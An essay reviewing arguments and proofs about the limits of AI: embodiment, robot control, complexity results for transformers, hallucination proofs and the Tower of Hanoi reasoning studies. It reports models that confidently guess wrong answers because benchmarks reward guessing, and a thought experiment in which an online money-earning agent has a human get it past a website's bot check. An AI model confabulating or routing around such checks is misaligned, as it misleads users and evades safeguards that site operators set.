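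Daniel Story's comment sharpens this point by counting motor control among our core cognitive abilities. On that view, the alien might be intelligent and still fail Chen and colleagues' own test of doing almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control isn't cognitive, or that it falls under the exceptions that "almost all" allows. But the second answer works only if the exceptions are few, and judging whether a shelf will hold, packing a car boot and finding the way out of a building all seem to involve thought as well as muscles.

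### Evidence from people and kittens

Paralysed patients provide better evidence than aliens do about whether exercising intelligence requires a body. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises a workshop that the Santa Fe Institute held in April 2022. There, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that drugs which block signals from nerves to muscles can leave a patient unable to move but fully conscious, with little loss of mental ability. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome, some of whom have written books by blinking.

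Because these people all had working bodies first, their cases are strong evidence against the idea that thinking requires movement while it happens, but almost no evidence against the idea that developing the ability to think requires a body. Participants at the workshop all accepted that the body plays an important part in human development, but they disagreed about what follows for machines. Some thought an AI system might learn well from recordings of what infants see and hear. The psychologist Linda Smith thought this could be effective, but that the system might lack an infant's general capacity for learning, because children choose what to look at and pick up.

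A 1963 experiment supports her. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness, then put them in pairs into a lit apparatus. One kitten walked about while the other rode on a trolley that the first kitten moved as it walked, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kittens later passed tests such as avoiding an apparent drop and blinking at an approaching object.

The kitten on the trolley had a body too, but it had no control over what it saw. Although people cite the experiment to show that learning requires a body, it better supports Conner's point about feedback. It also tested only visually guided behaviour, so it is weak evidence about learning law or algebra.

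Mitchell argues more broadly that human intelligence is not "all in the brain". She cites research suggesting that the brain's systems for thinking are closely tied to its systems for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through bodily ones, as everyday metaphors suggest (we "grasp" a point). AI researchers, she argues, have mostly treated the brain as an information processor and the body as its input and output devices. She adds that emotions and social life help make intelligence possible, and that we don't know whether anyone could separate them from it.

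Some of the evidence goes beyond correlation. At the Santa Fe workshop, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto reported that people become worse at understanding related words when experimenters use magnetic pulses to disrupt the brain's motor areas. The experiments suggest that we understand "kick" partly with brain machinery that evolved for kicking, but not that we need a leg to understand it. They also don't show whether a system with a different history could understand the word in some other way. Mitchell's evidence is mostly about how human intelligence works. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who equates intelligence with raw computing power, but a weaker reason to think that machines need bodies.

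### Feedback without a body

If feedback is what matters, software might supply it. Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, suggests that embodiment is less about having a body than about acting in a situation. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue for a similar view. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes, and learning from experience.

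Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding, which is some contact with a world outside the system's symbols. They don't think it needs a body, by which they mean a spatial presence in the physical world. Of the four properties of intelligence they consider, they say only prediction can do without grounding, as language models show. The other three need it because an ungrounded system can't rank situations as better or worse, or find out what its actions cause. But the outside world can be digital. A programming agent can run a real experiment by changing one line of code and running the tests to see what breaks.

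One thought experiment describes a language model with tools and memory that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes, compares what each line of work brings in and shifts its effort accordingly. A cooperative human carries out its instructions when it needs to transfer money, verify an identity or get past a website's check for bots. The arrangement works only because a human is available to do these things, so a critic could say the agent is just using someone else's body. That seems a little harsh, since the ideas all come from the agent, and Stephen Hawking also relied on assistants for physical tasks.

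The argument depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan grant that a feel for how physical things behave may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require that feel, which is true on their four criteria. If general intelligence means doing almost everything that people do with their minds, as Chen and colleagues propose, then a system's lack of any feel for weight and balance is a gap that needs explaining. Ma and Narayanan also concede that AI will probably arise first from embodied systems, because a rich enough digital world is hard to build. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the systems with the strongest claim to general intelligence are language models, not robots.

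The evidence counts strongly against the claim that all thinking requires a body. It also makes weaker the claim that nothing could become intelligent without one, though that claim may still hold for knowledge that people get by handling things.

### Robots with large brains and plain bodies

Engineers can also give a language model a body by having it control a robot. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, think this does less to settle the matter than it appears to, because such robots are only "weakly embodied".

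Between 2022 and 2024, AI models took over one part of robot control after another. At first a language model only planned, turning a request such as "clear the table" into steps. Then models that handle both images and text began to describe the scene for the planner, and other models wrote the code that moved the arm. Finally, developers merged these parts into one network, known as a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

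One such model, RT-X, drew on a collection of 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, mostly arms. For each movement it produces seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. Each number can take one of 256 values. If the range of movement is a metre, the gripper's position changes in steps of about four millimetres, which is precise enough to pick up an orange but not to thread a needle. Models of this kind issue a command 3 to 10 times a second. A glass that slips from the gripper can fall half a metre in a third of a second, before the slower models react.

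An animal's body does some of the work of sensing and control. The facets of a house fly's eye are packed more densely towards the front. As the fly moves, things to the side cross its view faster than things ahead, and the spacing compensates, so the same simple circuit can detect motion all over the eye. Some machines walk stably with no motor or controller, through physics alone. The robots in Hoffmann and Patni's review make little use of such effects. Their models leave out the joints, the springiness of the materials and the contact forces, and represent any robot arm as a gripper at a point in space.

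Hoffmann and Patni think this simplification also lets one model control many different robots. They see a trade-off, because the more a model takes account of each robot's own body, the less it can carry over from one robot to another.

Hoffmann and Patni see a further obstacle in how robots learn. In most of the datasets, a person steers the robot by remote control and the model learns to imitate the recording. They compare the robot to the kitten on the trolley. The robot has one advantage over the kitten, since its recordings can include motor commands as well as images, but it still can't try something and see what happens.

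Hoffmann and Patni regard the trade-off between variety and transfer as a limitation in principle, with only partial workarounds, and the passive collection of data as another fundamental limitation. Both apply to large models that learn from recordings of many robots, not to every robot that learns. They say a robot that learns by trial and error in a single body, often with much of the practice in simulation, would avoid both. For the large models, they recommend recording the training data from the robot's own viewpoint. They also mention that a large model might set the speed and direction of walking and leave the rest to fast low-level controllers, somewhat as the brain leaves much of walking to the spinal cord. If animals divide the work this way, leaving the joints out of the model may be less of a mistake than the phrase "weakly embodied" suggests.

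They also compare these robots with the rule-based machines that Dreyfus criticised. Learned models are far more flexible, and robots can reduce the frame problem by looking again and replanning as they go. But most of the intelligence is still in a central planner whose knowledge comes largely from text and images. Such a planner can produce a good description of how to ride a bicycle but give almost no help to a robot that is trying to ride one.

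### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. We are all so good at perceiving and moving that we fail to notice how hard they are.

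The paradox no longer holds for conversation. In 2021, Mitchell included holding a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. By 2025, GPT-4.5 could pass for a human in text chats. Conversation was as complex as before, but developers had found a way for machines to learn it from an enormous supply of examples.

This suggests that manual skill is hard for machines partly because they have few examples to learn from. People have put trillions of words on the internet but, as Hoffmann and Patni observe, there is "no touch on the Internet", and touch data from one robot hand may be of little use to another. If this shortage is the main problem, simulation and large fleets of working robots could ease it. Moravec's explanation would then explain why people find these skills easy, but it wouldn't help predict how long machines will lack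 them.

It is harder to say whether the gap between mental and manual competence is closing. The results up to 2024 are modest. Training on data from several robots improved performance on tasks the model had trained on, but the RT-X study had not yet examined how well it would transfer to new robots. Another group trained a single network to control arms, quadcopters and four-legged robots, and found that navigation data could make it better at handling objects. The most agile machines of the period, such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas, owed their agility to careful engineering, not learning. These results show progress in manual skill, but not that a robot could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and do the washing-up. Two years is a long time in this field, so they are also a poor guide to what robots can do in late 2026.

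A convincing answer would come from independent trials in homes the robot had never entered, with objects it had never handled, measuring how often it succeeded and how long a job it could finish. Even good results would have to be compared with AI's progress on computer-based work. METR estimates that the length of software task the best models complete half the time more than tripled in about half a year. If the length of the longest chore a robot could manage had doubled over the same period, the gap would still have widened despite the robot's large improvement.

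## What mathematical proofs about neural networks rule out

Trials can show that robots fail in unfamiliar kitchens today, but not that they always will. A mathematical proof can show that a machine will always fail at something, provided the machine meets the proof's assumptions. Several such proofs about neural networks exist, and the mathematics is mostly sound. Mistakes tend to come from applying a theorem to a machine or task it doesn't cover.

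### One unit and two inputs

A threshold unit, like the one at the end of Minsky and Papert's perceptron, fires if the weighted total of its inputs reaches a threshold. It cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a unit with weights a and b and threshold t computes XOR for inputs x and y. Then:

- t > 0, because the unit stays off when both inputs are 0.
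- a ≥ t, because it fires when only x is 1.
- b ≥ t, because it fires when only y is 1.
- a + b < t, because it stays off when both are 1.

But if a and b are each at least t, their sum is at least 2t, which is more than t because t is positive. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however the network is trained.

Adding a second layer solves the problem. Let unit h1 fire if x + y ≥ 1 and unit h2 fire if x + y ≥ 2, and let the output unit fire if h1 − h2 ≥ 1.

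| x | y | h1 (at least one) | h2 (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert already knew all of this. Their perceptron can also compute XOR if one of its detectors receives both inputs. XOR is the two-point case of a more general problem, telling whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. They proved that a perceptron can solve this problem only if at least one single detector receives input from all the points.

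Minsky and Papert's conjecture that networks with several layers would be sterile went beyond their proofs, and they said it was important to find out whether it was right. They knew a training rule for a single layer that always finds suitable weights if any exist, but nothing comparable for several layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, could train networks with several layers, including on XOR. The networks worked even though backpropagation doesn't guarantee that it will find the best weights, and the guarantee that Minsky and Papert wanted was never found.

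Earlier language models had a similar limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) discusses trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. A trigram model has to make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". Since one sentence needs "her mind" and the other "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time on average. This theorem will always hold for trigram models, but it doesn't apply to a model that can look back eight words, because that model can see the "She" or "He".

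### Answering at once or writing out the steps

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. A longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that, because of this, a transformer that has to answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of threshold units can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of units that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The two-layer XOR network is a tiny example. TC⁰ is a small class by the standards of complexity theory, but it includes sorting a list and multiplying long numbers.

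The proof assumes that the network stores its internal numbers with limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This assumption matters little, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for precision far beyond anything practical. Merrill and Sabharwal think parallelism causes the limits. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware can do most of the calculations at the same time, and the problems in TC⁰ are the ones that suit such hardware best. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any design that scales equally well to have similar limits.

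Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and somebody lists a long series of swaps ("second and fifth, first and third") and asks where the ball ends up. Most specialists believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can immediately name the right cup for lists of every length, though this depends on a conjecture that nobody has proved.

But the task becomes easy if the model may write out its working. After each swap of the cups, it writes down where the ball is. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so producing it takes very little computation. Ten thousand swaps take ten thousand lines, but the work per line stays small.

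Merrill and Sabharwal later proved a general version of this. If the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that also grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. This covers most of what people use computers for. It excludes problems such as finding perfect play in chess on ever larger boards, but no ordinary computer can solve those in polynomial time either, and presumably no person can.

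So the limit on answering at once was real, and developers got around it by letting models write out steps before answering. But the model has to produce these steps one after another, which gives up some of the parallelism that made transformers attractive. The theorem shows that some setting of the weights gets every step right, but not that training will find it. Landgrebe and Smith raise the same objection to universal approximation. A trained model may make a mistake at any step, so LeCun's worry about compounding errors still applies.

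The limit on answering at once may also matter less in practice than it seems to. A network can follow the cups faster by working out the combined effect of swaps one and two, of three and four, and so on, all at the same time, and then combining those results in pairs. Each round halves the list, so twenty rounds can handle about a million swaps. Even if each round took five layers, a hundred layers would be enough. The number of rounds does grow with the length of the list, as the theorem requires, but so slowly that no user would type a list too long for the best possible network. That network would fail much sooner on tasks with no such shortcut, such as following an arbitrary computer program line by line.

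The theorem doesn't explain every mistake that writing out steps can fix. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. The theorem doesn't account for this difference, because counting letters is well within TC⁰. Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to the tokens, since the model receives the word as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters.

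### A proof that nobody can learn to imitate people

The theorems about perceptrons and transformers each concern one design. A broader theorem covers every method of machine learning, including those not yet invented. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that nobody could ever supply them. They don't claim that a human-like machine is impossible in principle, because they accept that human thought is a form of computation.

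The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. Ingenia can sample data without errors or bias, each item pairing a situation with something people might do in it, and can use any learning method at no cost. To succeed, Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks a human behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would.

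The proof connects this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. We could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than a coin flip, a perfect program would exist, and if it didn't, none would. The method would therefore let us solve the puzzle quickly. But nearly everyone in the field assumes that the hardest problems of this type, including this puzzle, can't be solved quickly. If that is right, Ingenia has no such method.

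Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of human thought, wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks, and that AGI cannot be inevitable in the near future. They also reject the idea of building the mind piece by piece, because engineers who could quickly make and join the pieces would have a fast way to do the whole task.

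The flaw is in the step from Ingenia's task to the puzzle. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a fast program could generate. A method that solves the puzzle has to work for all of those patterns, but Ingenia's method has to work only for human behaviour. It could do that perfectly and still fail on the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction.

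To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the labels on photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

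Guerzhoy argues that the proof establishes only that no method can learn every pattern quickly, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of its output don't help predict the next one. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly write grammatical sentences.

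One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out almost any procedure, including a scrambling one, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that people do such things with pen and paper. If the training data include the written steps, or a program for the procedure, learning becomes much easier. Without them, the task is impossible but also unnatural, like predicting messages in a secret code without the key. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to allow for learning methods that start with assumptions suited to their subject, as image networks do. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour too hard to learn, not that it is easy.

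If the theorem applied to learning from human examples in general, it would also apply to children. A child learns the language and manners of the people around her from a limited number of examples. She can do this because those examples have a structure and her brain is suited to it, and the proof leaves out both of these facts.

Another, simpler reason for doubt is that Ingenia's program only has to beat random choice. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard, but that is hard to believe for written replies. Language models often write acceptable replies to letters, and a random string of characters is almost never acceptable. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only a small part of what people do, or that the failure will appear in more complex situations, but neither claim follows from the theorem, so both would need to be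 tested. Even a sound version of the theorem would concern imitating people, and an engineer who wants a program to do accounts correctly doesn't need it to reproduce accountants' mistakes.

### Proofs that every model must hallucinate

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that no amount of scaling can remove them. Their main proof is a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor.

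A small version of the proof has three models and three yes-or-no questions. Model A answers yes to the first question, model B answers no to the second and model C answers yes to the third. If the correct answers are defined as no, yes and no, each model gets a question wrong. The full proof does the same for endless lists of models and questions, by defining the correct answer to each question as the opposite of the answer from the model at the same place in the list. Better training doesn't help, because the list can include every version of every model.

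The argument is valid, and its only assumption about the models is that a program could list them. But the proof constructs the correct answers entirely from the models' outputs. It shows that for any such list, there is some set of correct answers on which every model makes at least one mistake. It leaves open whether the facts of chemistry or French history are like that. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the proof presumes such a truth, defined outside the list of models. Their conclusion that hallucination-free language models are mathematically impossible still goes well beyond the theorem.

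The same theorem applies to people. Suppose we list everyone alive, give each person a different yes-or-no question, and define the correct answer as the opposite of whatever that person says. Everyone is then wrong about something, but we have learned nothing about how reliable people are.

In the proof, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination, because it differs from the correct answer. Anyone who thinks admitting ignorance is different from making something up will say that the theorem is about incomplete knowledge rather than hallucination.

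Mohsin and colleagues make another argument based on established facts. No program can solve Turing's halting problem, so any model that always answers yes or no when asked whether a program will eventually stop will be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it a perfect program. This argument too depends on requiring the model to answer. A cautious system could run each program for an hour, then say "it stops" if it had stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. It would never be wrong, although it would often be unhelpful. If people can't solve the problem in general either, they too must choose between sometimes being wrong and sometimes not answering.

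The published proofs also need checking. Mohsin and colleagues extend the diagonal argument to show that each model can be wrong about infinitely many questions. Their proof needs a formula that returns to every model infinitely often, but the one they use, the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, always equals k, so it visits each model only once. The error is easy to fix by visiting model 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on, and the result is true.

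The argument from finite size is that a model with a limited number of parameters can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. People can't either, so they look things up. A model with a search tool can do the same, and if it finds nothing, it can say so.

### Why models guess

The option of saying nothing is central to Kalai and colleagues' account. They distinguish the base model, which has learned only to predict text, from the model after further training. They prove that some hallucination is to be expected from base models even if the training text contains no errors. Unlike LeCun's argument about compounding errors, theirs doesn't depend on the model producing text one token at a time.

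Their starting point is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. In simplified form, they show that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − (a small correction) − δ.

The judging task uses an even mixture of true and false statements, so guessing is wrong half the time. The correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. For example, about 30% of the statements to which a well-calibrated model gives a 30% probability are true.

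Suppose a base model has never seen a certain person's birthday. It can only guess whether a proposed date is correct, so its error rate at judging dates is about one half. The formula then puts its error rate when writing a date close to 100%. The same result follows without the formula, because a well-calibrated model that has no idea of the date will spread its probability over all 365 days, and if it writes one down, it will nearly always be wrong.

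How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text, and Turing found a way to estimate that number. If a birdwatcher's notebook contains many species she has seen only once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen at all. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

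The result assumes that the model is calibrated and that there is no pattern to learn, so it has little bearing on arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule. It also doesn't make hallucination inevitable for finished products. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system isn't calibrated the way a base model is, and developers don't have to preserve that calibration in a finished product.

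Finished models still guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Many exams give students the same incentive, though students also learn outside school that making things up can be embarrassing.

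Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the chance p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and the model that is 30% sure would expect to lose six points by guessing.

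This would remove a reason for guessing, but it would work only as far as a model can estimate whether its answers are right. There is some evidence that models can do this. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which a network's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were right, and GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Even a model that could do this perfectly would have to leave some questions unanswered, so users would sometimes get no answer instead of a false one, which would be much better for a doctor checking a dose.

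### A checker that people trust

Letting a system abstain doesn't get round every theorem. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan allow it from the start and still find a conflict between three properties, which they define strictly:

- Accuracy: the system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- Trust: a group of people assume that the system is accurate.
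- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person can prove the solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can have all three. Suppose a system A checks whether computer programs always stop, and A always produces an output. Somebody writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs that the program always stops, the program runs forever. If A outputs anything else, the program stops at once.

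If A is accurate, it can't reply that the program stops, because the program would then run forever. So A gives a different reply, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

This resembles Gödel's construction, and like the sentence that Lucas cannot consistently assert, it doesn't separate people from machines. If the program consulted a careful programmer called Maria instead of A, colleagues who trust her could say that it will stop, but she would be wrong if she said so. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also give the right answer.

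Some obvious ways around the theorem fail. If developers train a new version of A to handle the troublesome program, somebody can write another program aimed at the new version. Letting A give probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25 isn't enough either, because there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time and on which A always abstains.

Relaxing the definition of human-level reasoning does work. The definition requires a system to solve every problem that a person can provably solve, so a system fails it by missing one strange program. A company could drop that requirement and lose very little, because a system that misses only programs of this kind would still be an excellent checker. More time can also help. In one version of the result, the question is whether a program stops within a given number of steps. The trick works only if the program has enough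 time to run the checker. A can't settle the troublesome case in fewer steps than that limit, but with somewhat more time it could run the program and see whether it stops.

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their examples are worst cases, but suggest that programs which call the system checking them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. That seems right, since an AI agent that reviews code may well have to review software that uses the same agent. Few programmers would want such software to behave contrary to the agent's verdict, although an attacker might.

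### A checklist for proofs of this kind

1. What exactly does the theorem cover? See whether another layer, a search tool or a page of written working would take a system outside it.
2. Does the machine fail on most cases, on some very long ones or on a single case built to defeat it?
3. Where do the data or the correct answers come from? If the proof lets them be anything at all, somebody still has to show that the real ones are like that.
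4. Does "I don't know" count as a failure?
5. Does the argument still work with a person in the machine's place? If so, it can't show that machines fall short of people.
6. Which sentences did the authors prove, and which are their opinion of what the proof means?

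## Whether systems can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

No theorem shows that a neural network must fail on a new kind of problem, but the suspicion that machines will fail this way is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" (quoted in Turing, 1950) and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. She expected it to help people with tasks such as calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that is tedious to work out by hand, and she explained step by step how it could do so.

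### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing agreed that Lovelace had no reason to credit Babbage's Analytical Engine with originality, but that didn't show the engine lacked it. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that thinks for itself, if such a machine is possible.

He also considered two later versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how people could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what they were taught, or come from following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought this version assumed that anybody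 who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who has read the rules of chess has, in a sense, all the information needed to find the best move, but a chess program can still show them a move they would never have found.

Surprise is a low standard, since dice can surprise us too. Turing's proposal for a learning machine was a better answer. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Today's neural networks are roughly this kind of machine. Nobody knows how to order a computer, step by step, to recognise a friend's face, but developers can train a network to do it. So Lovelace's remark may have been true of the engine she described, but it isn't true of these systems. A narrower worry is that a learning machine can cope only with problems like the ones it learned from.

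### From "John loves the girl" to "jump twice"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave this worry a theoretical basis. They began with systematicity, their term for the way the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". If people learned their own language from a phrasebook, we would expect some to know only one of these sentences, but we never meet such people.

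Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. A mind with symbols for John, the girl and loving, and a rule for combining them, can think both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John. Neural networks need not work that way, so someone could train one to handle "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A network might happen to be systematic, but nothing about networks in general would explain why every human mind is. If somebody built a network that did combine symbols by rules, Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the rules would explain why it was systematic and the network would merely implement them.

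This argument is about explanation and doesn't strictly predict that any network will fail, but it suggested where to look for failures. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published *Generalization without Systematicity*, which introduced the SCAN commands. They trained several recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers, on a random 80% of more than 20,000 commands. The best networks got over 99% of the remaining commands right.

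Then Lake and Baroni changed what the networks saw in training. The word "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs also appeared in various combinations, such as "walk twice". A child who knew what "jump" and "twice" meant could follow the command "jump twice" without help, but the best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. The networks also did badly when a command required a longer series of actions than any in training.

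Five years later, Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023) reported a success. They trained a transformer on many small puzzles with invented words. In one puzzle, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. The meanings changed with each puzzle, so the network had to learn to work them out from examples rather than memorise them. On a puzzle with 14 examples, it answered correctly about 82% of the time, and people did so about 81% of the time.

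Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this network became systematic because Lake and Baroni trained it to be. That is true, so the result doesn't explain why people are systematic, but it does refute the claim that neural networks can't be. The network needed a great deal of practice at combining words, as children do. It still had one weakness from 2018, which was that it failed when SCAN required longer outputs than it had practised.

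### The Tower of Hanoi

Length was also the difficulty in the best-known recent study of this question, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who worked at Apple, tested models that write out reasoning before they answer. They chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust without changing the rules. The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention.

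The tower is a stack of discs on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

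M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the length of the solution. The last column of the table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, almost always solved the puzzle with five discs. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with somewhat larger towers their accuracy fell to nearly zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although most were still well below their length limit. Even when the models were given the solution method and only had to carry out the steps, they failed at about the same number of discs.

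The fall in accuracy is too steep to be explained only by errors compounding at a constant rate, as in LeCun's argument. A model that solves a 31-move puzzle 95% of the time, making independent errors at a constant rate, should solve a 255-move puzzle about 66% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 solved it 18% of the time. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. Each move seems to have become less reliable in the larger puzzles, which is odd, because the rule for choosing the next move is the same for any number of discs.

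### Too long to write, or impossible

Within days, Lawsen (2025) raised two objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which he credits Claude Opus with writing. The first was that long answers run into output limits. Several models could produce at most 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 or 13 discs but not for 15. Some models stopped early, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the 15-disc solution, the models he tried nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

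The other objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution. The original study included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. But they had a good answer to the objection about length. With eight discs, the models typically made an illegal move around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of room. Stopping early to save space wouldn't explain putting a large disc on a small one. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, working with seven discs. It made its first illegal move at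 move 23 and wrote at move 63 that all the discs were in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

The short program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could reproduce the program from memory. Lawsen's test shows that the models knew the method, but they couldn't reliably follow it when asked for the full list of moves.

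A replication supports part of each side's case. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so output limits no longer mattered. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. On River Crossing, however, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people.

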